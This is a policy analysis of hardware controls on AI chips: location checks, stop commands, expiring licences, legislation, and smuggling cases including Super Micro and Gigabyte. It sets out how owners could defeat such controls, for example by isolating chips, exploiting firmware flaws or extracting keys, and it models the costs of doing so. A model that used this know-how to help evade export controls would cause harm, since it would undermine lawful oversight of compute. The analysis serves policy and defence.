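The cost might be acceptable. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that buyers would tolerate a price increase of 1 to 2 percent ordinarily and 5 percent if regulations required it. That is $300 to $600 on a $30,000 accelerator, or $1,500 with regulation. On a $2,000 gaming card it is $20 to $40, or $100 with regulation, which leaves little money for a second processor, sensors and a battery.

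Better location technology would still depend on the chip's package resisting tampering. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, put a 5G radio and the identity key inside the accelerator's package, so that timed replies avoid the delays of the owner's server. In their simulation, the landmark server rejected every reply that an attacker relayed over 300 kilometres of fibre. But they assume nobody can tamper with the package. If someone copied the key out of the package, more precise timing would only give a more accurate distance to the decoy.

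### How long it would take, and the chips already sold

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add a guarantee processor to the leading accelerator designs. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for developing the most advanced models:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the changeover would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip controls, which would take 18 months to four years to develop, with four more years for the chips to spread. The two estimates are not independent, because Onni Aarne worked on both. A version that operators could fit to existing servers might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

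That version would still need the owner's cooperation. Someone would have to visit the data centre, install the hardware and make sure it stayed there. Owners of lawful chips might agree in return for easier access to new ones. The owner of a smuggled H100 has nothing to gain, and Nvidia can't recall the chip without knowing where it is.

Unprotected chips also keep accumulating. According to Petrie and Aarne, the world's total Nvidia computing power grows about 2.3 times a year. If every new chip had strong protection from a certain day, and nobody retired the old ones, the unprotected share would fall quickly:

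after one year: 1 ÷ 2.3 = 43 percent

after two years: 1 ÷ 2.3² = 19 percent

after three years: 1 ÷ 2.3³ = 8 percent

In China the share would fall more slowly, because export controls limit the supply of new chips and repair firms keep old ones running. Older chips also remain useful for running finished models long after they are too slow to train the best ones. Chinese workshops were still rebuilding the RTX 3090 when that card was more than three years old.

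## Can a chip be disabled once a hostile owner has it?

A location check can show officials that a chip has probably gone to China, but it leaves the chip running. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want the maker or a government to be able to disable a chip remotely after sale. The maker could send the chip a command to stop, give it an operating licence that expires unless renewed, or cut the owner off from updates, repairs and support.

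A hostile owner will probably disconnect the chip from the internet, so its designers have to decide whether it should keep working without a signal. A control fails open if the chip keeps working when no signal arrives, and fails closed if the chip stops. Electric door locks involve the same choice, since in a power cut a fire exit should unlock and a bank vault should stay locked.

### A stop command has to reach the chip

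A stop command is a short message that the maker signs with a private key. The chip checks the signature and switches itself off, either until another message arrives or permanently, by blowing a fuse on the die. If the chip didn't check the signature, anyone who could send it a message could switch it off.

If the owner unplugs the network cable, a command to disable the chip never arrives and the chip keeps working. The owner can also stay connected and set his server to drop messages from the chip's maker, because an accelerator normally has no internet connection of its own and receives everything through that server. Training a model needs no outside connection once the data is in the building. A company that sells access to a model can keep its accelerators off the internet by putting a separate server between them and its customers.

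A stop command could still work against an owner who didn't expect it, and if it disabled the chip permanently, it would need to reach it only once. The maker therefore has a reason to keep the command secret, but once the first few chips stopped, other smugglers would know to disconnect theirs. The command would then mostly reach chips owned by law-abiding companies.

### An operating licence that runs out

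An expiring licence reverses the default, because the chip stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue. One way to build it is:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number.
2. The owner sends the number and the chip's identity to the issuer, which could be the maker or a government agency.
3. The issuer decides whether the chip may keep running, and signs a licence for that number and a fixed amount of running time.
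4. The die checks the signature and counts down the time. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The die has to do the counting because the owner controls any clock on the board and could set it back. If the die keeps the count in ordinary memory, it loses the count when the power is cut and needs a new licence at every restart. Storage that survives a power cut would avoid this, but it would give the owner something else to tamper with.

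Disconnecting the chip doesn't defeat this design. The chip also doesn't have to be online to receive a licence, since the owner can carry the number out and the licence back on a memory stick. Supporters call this offline licensing, and it could suit secure data centres with no internet connection.

A smuggler could use the same memory stick. A front company in Kuala Lumpur could request licences for chips in Shenzhen and forward the licences there, so the issuer needs separate evidence of where each chip is. That evidence has to come from an inspector or from a timed reply, which requires a connection. A smuggler who can fool the location check can therefore get a licence. Licensing does give the issuer a way to act on a failed check, by refusing to renew when a chip stops replying or an inspector can't find it.

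#### How long should a licence last?

A chip diverted at a random moment has, on average, half its licence left. If the chip is useful for three years, the smuggler gets this share of its useful life:

45 days ÷ 1,095 days = 4 percent with a 90-day licence

183 days ÷ 1,095 days = 17 percent with a one-year licence

A careful smuggler would renew just before moving the chip and get twice as much.

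Short licences are harder on honest owners. A company with 100,000 chips would need about 400,000 renewals a year with 90-day licences, and 36.5 million with daily ones. If one renewal in 10,000 failed and wasn't fixed in time, about 40 chips a year would stop working with 90-day licences, and 3,650 with daily ones.

Owners could protect themselves against issuer outages by renewing early. If they renewed 90-day licences halfway through, the issuer would have to be out of reach for 45 days before any chip's licence ran out, but a diverted chip would also have at least 45 days left when it was taken. Early renewal doesn't help if the chips lose their count in a power cut. Every chip in the data centre would then need a new licence at once, and the whole site could stay down if the issuer was offline that day.

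#### The contest moves to the die

A licence check in the die would still work if the chip were moved to another board, so an attacker would have to defeat the die itself. Opening the chip wouldn't let him forge a licence, because the die holds only the public key for checking signatures. Location checks are weaker in this respect because they depend on a private key inside the chip. The attacker would have to make the die accept a bad licence or skip the check. A firmware flaw would be the easiest way, since one discovery could work on every chip of that model. Nvidia's own development driver disabled its cryptocurrency limiter, and a licence meant for factory testing could similarly bypass the restriction if it weren't tied to a single chip.

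Interfering with the circuits is slow because the attacker has to work on each chip separately. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of independent licence checks across the die, so that defeating a few of them would not free the chip. The paper describes a concept rather than a finished product. An attacker who stole the licence issuer's private key would get round all of these checks at once, on every chip that accepts licences signed with that key.

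An H100 already in China has no licence check, and its owner can refuse any update that would add one. A disabled chip would still contain valuable high-bandwidth memory, though there is little evidence that workshops can remove it intact from an ordinary accelerator.

### Withholding updates, repairs and support

A maker can also make a chip less useful by refusing to support it. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman compares remote disabling with the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. The jet has no secret kill switch, despite rumours, but it needs constant maintenance, software updates, and intelligence for mapping and targeting. A former US defence official said that all of this flows through the United States, which can block it.

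AI chips depend on their maker much less. An accelerator needs no stream of intelligence, and a driver that works today will still work if the owner takes the chip offline. Someone in China can download a newer driver through a computer abroad and carry it over. The chip gradually becomes less useful as new AI software requires drivers that the owner can't get or that no longer support it.

Withheld repairs would matter more if nobody else did them. At the middle of the two-to-five-year range that industry sources give for the time between repairs, about a quarter of working chips would fail each year. Suppose that independent shops could fix 80 percent of those, so that only 5 percent of the chips were lost each year:

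without repairs: 0.75³ = 42 percent still working after three years

with repairs: 0.95³ = 86 percent still working after three years

The 80 percent figure is an assumption, because the Shenzhen repair firms don't publish success rates. But even with no repairs, the owner would get most of the work he could expect from the chips over three years.

Congress is considering the same approach for chipmaking machines. Eastland reports that the Match Act would require companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, to get US permission to service restricted tools. An earlier version would have banned servicing them. The approach should work better for these machines than for AI chips, because very few people outside ASML can maintain its machines, while independent firms in Shenzhen already repair AI chips.

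| Design | If a hostile owner disconnects the chip | If an honest owner loses contact | How a hostile owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | It keeps working | Nothing happens | Disconnect the chip or filter its messages |
| Expiring licence | It stops when the licence runs out | It stops too, unless he renews in time | Defeat the check in the die, steal the issuer's key or deceive the issuer |
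| Withheld support | It keeps working, and loses value slowly | He misses updates for a while | Use independent repair shops and downloaded software |

### The H20 summons and Nvidia's reply

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also mentioned US lawmakers' call for chip tracking. The United States had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

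Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Tang's account includes no technical evidence that the H20 could be disabled, and it would be hard for Nvidia to prove to a suspicious government that it couldn't be. A Chinese owner could protect an H20 from a stop command by isolating it from outside networks, but that wouldn't help if the chip had a hidden expiry date.

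In August NVIDIA published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create a single point of failure. It notes that NVIDIA's processors are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It adds that governments and companies worked together to remove the Spectre and Meltdown flaws after researchers found them in processors, and that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them.

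The statement describes optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote wipe, as acceptable. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could read the messages because it had access to the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government gave up the programme after strong opposition.

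### What the bills would and wouldn't do

The Chip Security Act is about locating chips, and its supporters have tried to keep it separate from efforts to disable them. *Action Alert* (2026), by FDD Action, which backs the Act, describes a clause in the March version meant to ensure that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, put more detailed wording in an amendment to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down when it leaves a permitted area.

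Under one clause, the Chip Security Act doesn't order the Secretary to require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates this when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A separate clause leaves the department's other export powers intact, so a future administration could try to use them to make an operating licence a condition of export, although it would have to argue against the evident intent of Congress.

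Under Huizenga's wording, the Act also doesn't require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and it exempts products not designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 5090s that workshops rebuild would therefore be exempt, whereas the Senate bill would cover them. Congress had not released the final text when Eastland wrote in early December, so the final clauses could differ.

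In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up without a valid licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The licence requirement would be harder to build than the tracking, and he wanted to ask chip companies how they would do it. The Act that he and Huizenga introduced later that month was about detecting diversion, and it would not let anyone disable a diverted chip.

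In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would propose operating licences in a new bill the following year. Accounts of the interview differ on when a chip would need a valid licence. Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* says a chip would need a valid licence to run at all. A smuggler could avoid a check made only on connection by keeping the chip offline. A check before the chip runs would stop it from working unless its licence was verified, and is closer to what Foster proposed in 2025.

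Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes rewarding companies for adding such features instead of requiring them to. Under his plan, a firm in a country with a high risk of smuggling could import 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. He designed the plan for an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government has since rescinded, but the same incentive could work under other rules. Features that limit a chip's use would qualify only if they resisted or revealed tampering and were hard to bypass, for example because removing them would take significant time or money for every chip.

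Burga would not rely on these features to make exports to China or Russia safe, because a motivated state might defeat them. He supports them for allies and neutral countries, where they would make diversion less attractive. He accepts that some of the features would take years of research. He would let companies prove their designs by paying outsiders to attack them.

His draft rule would let a chip slow down instead of stopping, for instance by cutting the speed of its links to other chips. An honest owner whose licence lapsed by mistake could then keep running small jobs, but so could a smuggler. An H100 with slow links would be poor for training large models, but it would still have 80 GB of fast memory, so it would run finished models better than a rebuilt RTX 4090.

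### Does Nvidia's objection apply to a published licence?

NVIDIA's statement makes a convincing argument against a secret stop command. A thief with the signing key could stop every chip the command could reach, and secrecy would keep outside experts from finding flaws before criminals did. Smugglers would keep their chips offline, where the command could not reach them.

A published licence scheme is less dangerous in this respect. Someone who stole the issuer's key could sign licences that keep chips running, including smuggled ones, but couldn't use them to stop a chip. To do that, the thief would have to prevent renewals, for example by taking down the issuer's servers, and owners would have until their licences ran out to respond.

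Both designs have a single point of failure, and this is perhaps a bigger problem for the licence. If an issuer lost its key, went bankrupt or made a mistake in its records, chips would stop working without any attack. Several independent issuers would make that less likely, but each would have a key to protect. A licence check also adds circuits and firmware that may contain mistakes. If the makers publish the design, experts can look for those mistakes before the chips go on sale, but nobody can correct a mistake in the silicon afterwards.

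The Clipper comparison is weaker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Clipper was a secret government programme for reading messages, while location software would be open, read no data and need no new hardware. An operating licence could also be open and read none of the owner's data, but a strong one would need new hardware. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a Clipper user could keep the chip's encryption and still evade the government's access. A hostile owner would look for the same kind of flaw in a licence check.

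Publication doesn't answer Nvidia's point about user control. A buyer can know about the licence and agree to it, but if he could switch it off, it would be useless against smuggling. Nvidia's position on consent has also changed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some foreign cloud companies will have to use Nvidia's tracking software, which used to be optional for them, though it can't disable their chips.

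Kellerman objects to remote disabling, which he calls an enormous transfer of power to the United States. He thinks Washington could plausibly order companies to shut chips down in wartime. An expiring licence would make this easier, because officials would only have to stop the renewals. A foreign owner could not protect the chips by isolating them, since the licence would still expire. A longer licence would give that owner more time to find other chips, but it would give a smuggler the same extra time.

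## Are controls that experts can defeat still worth having?

Every control described so far has a weak point that a skilled owner might exploit. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Joseph Hoefer (2025), a Washington government relations strategist, argues that tracking would therefore punish the wrong people. Smugglers already hide behind resellers and shell companies, he says, and would evade tracking as well. Honest firms would meanwhile pay for unproven systems and spend time reporting false alarms, a result he calls "regulatory theater".

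He also objects that a system that tracks the world's best chips would attract attackers, and that a chip's location is of little use unless officials also know who is using it. Tracking can also make customers trust a chipmaker less. China, for example, summoned Nvidia over the H20 before any tracking law existed.

Some technical criticism applies to designs in which the chip determines its own position, rather than those in which an outside server does so using signed, timed replies. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys warns of huge costs and easy evasion with chips that find their own position by radio. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits, points out that a private data centre could fool such a chip by imitating the servers it uses to locate itself.

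The direct cost also looks small. Avellar estimates under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. With a million exported chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. The people who investigate alarms would cost more, and Hoefer is right that honest companies would have to answer many of their questions.

Supporters reply that a control only has to make smuggling more expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the Chip Security Act, argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips, which is much harder than faking the location of one.

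Ordinary paperwork checks provide some evidence for this view. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes allegations that three men tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using forged end-user certificates and phony buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the sale, even though forging a certificate takes no technical skill. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

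### What an attack has to cost

A simple model shows when a beatable control would still deter a smuggler. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose he buys a chip for $30,000 and can resell it in China for $40,000. To get past the control, he pays a technician $500 per chip, and the work ruins 5 percent of the chips:

0.95 × $40,000 − $30,000 − $500 = $7,500 expected gain per chip

Now suppose that someone first has to spend $5 million developing the attack, which then works on every chip of that model:

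$5,000,000 ÷ $7,500 = about 667 chips to recover the cost

A large smuggling ring would pass that number quickly. But if the attack needs no development and costs $10,000 in laboratory work for each chip, the result is quite different:

0.95 × $40,000 − $30,000 − $10,000 = −$2,000 per chip

The smuggler now loses money on every chip, and selling more of them only increases the loss.

| Cost of the attack | Resale price | Result for 100 chips | Result for 1,000 chips | Result for 10,000 chips |
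|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million once, then $500 per chip | $40,000 | −$4.25 million | +$2.5 million | +$70 million |
| $10,000 per chip | $40,000 | −$0.2 million | −$2 million | −$20 million |
| $10,000 per chip | $60,000 | +$1.7 million | +$17 million | +$170 million |

A control can therefore deter smugglers even if experts know how to defeat it, as long as defeating it takes expensive work on every chip. Extracting identity keys requires such work, while exploiting a firmware flaw is closer to the $5 million attack.

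The last row of the table shows that a higher resale price makes more expensive attacks profitable. At $40,000, any attack that costs more than $8,000 per chip is unprofitable. At $60,000, the limit is $27,000. Prices can rise that much. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 have tripled in price. Chip designers can make an attack more expensive, but they can't control what Chinese buyers will pay, and successful export controls push that price up.

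A smuggler who spends $500 on work per chip and resells each for $40,000 breaks even if he loses about 24 percent of his chips, whether to failed repairs or customs seizures. Better policing at the border can therefore make up for a weaker control in the chip.

The model so far assumes that the smuggler has to defeat the control. With a location check he doesn't, because a diverted chip keeps working after it stops replying. What he risks is his front company, which may not be able to buy more chips once the seller notices. Suppose that a convincing new front costs $1 million to set up:

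$1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 chips = $1,000 per chip

$1,000,000 ÷ 100 chips = $10,000 per chip

The deterrent effect of a location check depends heavily on how many chips a new customer can buy before the first ones have to reply to it. If each front company can buy 1,000 chips before the seller cuts it off, the smuggler will keep setting up new fronts. If each can buy only 100, the cost of setting them up takes his whole $10,000 margin.

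### The Super Micro case

The scheme alleged in the largest known prosecution involved almost no technical skill. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the allegations prosecutors made in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

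They allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia use false documents to order the servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

To account for the servers, the group allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto the replicas and their boxes. Avellar adds that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

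The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was set for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang was still a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

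*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is too optimistic in arguing that more in-person checks would detect any diversion because the chips' actual locations would no longer match the declared inventory. In this case, the conspirators supplied dummies with stickers that matched the inventory. An inspector would have exposed the fraud by checking whether a few of them could produce a cryptographic signature.

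A remote location check would also have needed a deadline for connecting each chip, because the buyer claimed to be storing the servers, which would have excused them for failing to respond. If the deadline had been 60 days after delivery, every server in the $510 million shipment would have been overdue by mid-July 2025, weeks before the manufacturer's audit and about five months before the government inspection in December. Servers from earlier purchases would have missed the deadline sooner.

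The alarm would also have had to reach the right people. One of the accused was on the manufacturer's board, and the group had allegedly been deceiving its compliance team for more than a year. If the alarm had gone only to the company, the group might have responded with another false document. Sending it to the chipmaker and the Commerce Department as well would be safer.

Someone could have caught this buyer without tracking anything. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies it as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and reports officials' view that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its servers needed. That figure is about right. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts:

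$2.5 billion ÷ $300,000 = about 8,300 servers

8,300 × 10 kilowatts = 83 megawatts, before cooling

Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a site of this size would have stood out. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, not a red flag. The case supports Hoefer's preference for better customer checks, and it also shows why location checks would be useful when a seller has a commercial reason not to question its customers.

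The hair dryer would still work under the Chip Security Act if the Commerce Department accepted an inventory based on serial-number stickers.

### The Gigabyte rack

Bloomberg found the Blackwell rack in the Shanghai loan filings only because the borrower had listed its serial number. Gigabyte, which made the rack, said on 30 November 2026 that it had shipped it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte would not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached China.

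Gigabyte had followed the rules. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the company shipped the rack as a sample unit, with the required export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. Newsbricks (2026) adds that the customer was not among the seven Southeast Asian firms that Washington had blacklisted the week before. The sale would still have passed a check against the official list.

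Under the 60-day rule, the rack's 72 chips would have been overdue in early 2026. Bloomberg's discovery came at least nine months later, a large part of the about three years when an accelerator is most useful. Gigabyte made more small deliveries to the same customer after the first, and a warning might have stopped some of them. The customer could have claimed that a sample was sitting unused in a laboratory, but an inspector could easily have asked about 72 chips in one rack that weren't reporting.

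Even a perfect location check would have left the rack in Shanghai, and it might have led to a lost customer for Gigabyte rather than a prosecution. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation and says it will stop supplying the company if it broke the agreement. Malaysia says it will cooperate with the United States but admits that it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips.

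### The B300s on an open network

The unprotected monitoring software that led Lava to 32 restricted B300s also showed each processor's unique identifier. The Vanguard USA reports that 374 of the processors Lava found at Chinese addresses were Blackwell models, and that about 86 percent of those were in groups of eight, as in an AI server.

Lava warned that its findings did not establish an export violation. A signed, timed reply could have helped show where the processors were. If they were in Malaysia and only their traffic passed through China, a fast reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would have cleared the owner, because processors in China could not have replied fast enough. Nvidia could also look up the published identifiers in its sales records, if the records include them, and ask the original buyers what happened.

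Nobody has said how these processors reached the network. In a separate case in August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of B300s to China. According to Tom's Hardware, they used a server trading firm that already had approval to buy the chips, so the sellers had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

Other cases are equally low-tech. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a Texas businessman who worked from a vacant office suite and declared his Nvidia chips as "Computer Servers". Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Another man, in New Jersey, allegedly hired workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The Chinese universities that C4ADS identified bought their chips through uncredentialed companies, as part of larger contracts.

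| Case | How it came to light | What a location check with a 60-day deadline would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Criminal investigation, with camera footage of the dummies | Thousands of silent chips by July 2025 at the latest |
| Gigabyte rack | A serial number in loan documents | 72 silent chips by early 2026 |
| B300s | Open monitoring software | Silent chips, or proof that they were outside China |

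None of these smugglers is known to have altered a chip. Sellers mostly trusted documents and stickers, so the smugglers didn't need to attack anything else. The cases may not be typical, since skilled smugglers are less likely to get caught, but they include some of the largest schemes investigators have described.

### What a missing signal is worth

Chips go silent for many innocent reasons, so a missing reply can't prove diversion. How suspicious it is depends on how many honest chips are also silent. Suppose that a country has 100,000 registered chips, of which smugglers have taken 1,000. All the stolen chips are silent, and so are 2 percent of the other 99,000, because of repairs, storage or network faults:

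1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,980) = 34 percent

An inspector who checked chips at random would find that 1 in 100 had been diverted. Checking only silent chips would raise that to about 1 in 3. The other two thirds would still belong to honest owners, as Hoefer expects, but the inspector could resolve many of those cases with a phone call or a network log.

Silence is much weaker evidence of diversion if installing the software is voluntary. If half of the honest owners never installed it, their roughly 50,000 chips would be silent too, and a silent chip would have only about a 2 percent chance of having been diverted. Nvidia's tracking had this weakness before the company made enrolment compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

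The number of chips that stop replying, and when they stop, can help show why. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips should lose four or five a year, a few at a time. If 500 stop replying in the same week and don't come back, hardware faults are an unlikely cause. A power cut could stop them all at once, but they would start replying again when the power returned.

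Investigators can sometimes check chips without traveling. Avellar suggests that officials could ask an owner to send particular chips to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A buyer who had resold them to someone in Shanghai would struggle to get them back in time.

A chip's silence is useful only if someone investigates it. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls the current arrangement "kind of an honor-based system" and says in-person inspections don't really happen. The government has requested money for 1,077 positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce for export controls. Even with a larger staff, a list of silent chips would help inspectors decide where to go.

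A location check can also do harm if officials trust it too much. Someone who had found a firmware flaw could make thousands of missing chips appear to reply on time, and inspectors might then skip the warehouse they most needed to visit. Avellar cites a precedent from the 1980s, when international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on routine visits to declared sites, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Officials would need to inspect some sites at random, including those whose chips replied on time.

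*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes determined owners from legitimate buyers. Verification can't force a determined owner to do anything once he has the chips, but it can discourage a legitimate buyer from reselling them, because that buyer can still lose future supplies or face sanctions. In the cases above, the chips all seem to have passed through a legitimate buyer or a front posing as one.

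### Would smugglers then hire hardware specialists?

If location checks made stickers useless, smugglers might turn to the workshops that rebuild cards. The best reason to expect this is the reported trade in high-bandwidth memory, where dealers apparently found packaging firms and skilled technicians once the price of a memory stack reached $4,000. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* cautions that no agency has publicly confirmed the operation, but if the account is right, a change in export rules created demand for hardware skill and dealers were able to meet it.

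A scheme as large as the one in the Super Micro case could easily afford an attack that had to be developed only once. At eight chips per server, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 67,000 chips, so a $5 million attack that worked on all of them would cost about $75 per chip. If each chip had to be attacked separately at $10,000, the total would be $670 million, and the conspirators would need a laboratory that could process them all without ruining many.

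Smugglers would probably try cheaper methods first. They could set up new fronts faster, bribe someone who keeps the chip register, or look for buyers who are exempt from the checks. They could also leave the chips in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese users, although the November 2026 rule now restricts that. After trying these methods, they would look for a software flaw. Extracting keys chip by chip would be close to the last resort.

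A hardware operation would also be harder to keep secret. Faking the location of thousands of chips would take technicians, equipment and months of work, and every extra employee could report it. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. Applied Materials, a maker of chip equipment, received a $252 million penalty in February 2026. An informant would get between $25 million and $76 million from a penalty that size. The reward would be much smaller if the smuggler were a shell company that couldn't pay the full fine.

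These costs matter to people who smuggle for profit. A government that wanted a few thousand chips for weapons research might accept losing $2,000 on each one, or $20 million on 10,000 of them. It might also have the laboratory needed to defeat the controls. A location check would at most slow such a buyer's purchase, and the seller's checks before export would matter more than anything built into the chip.
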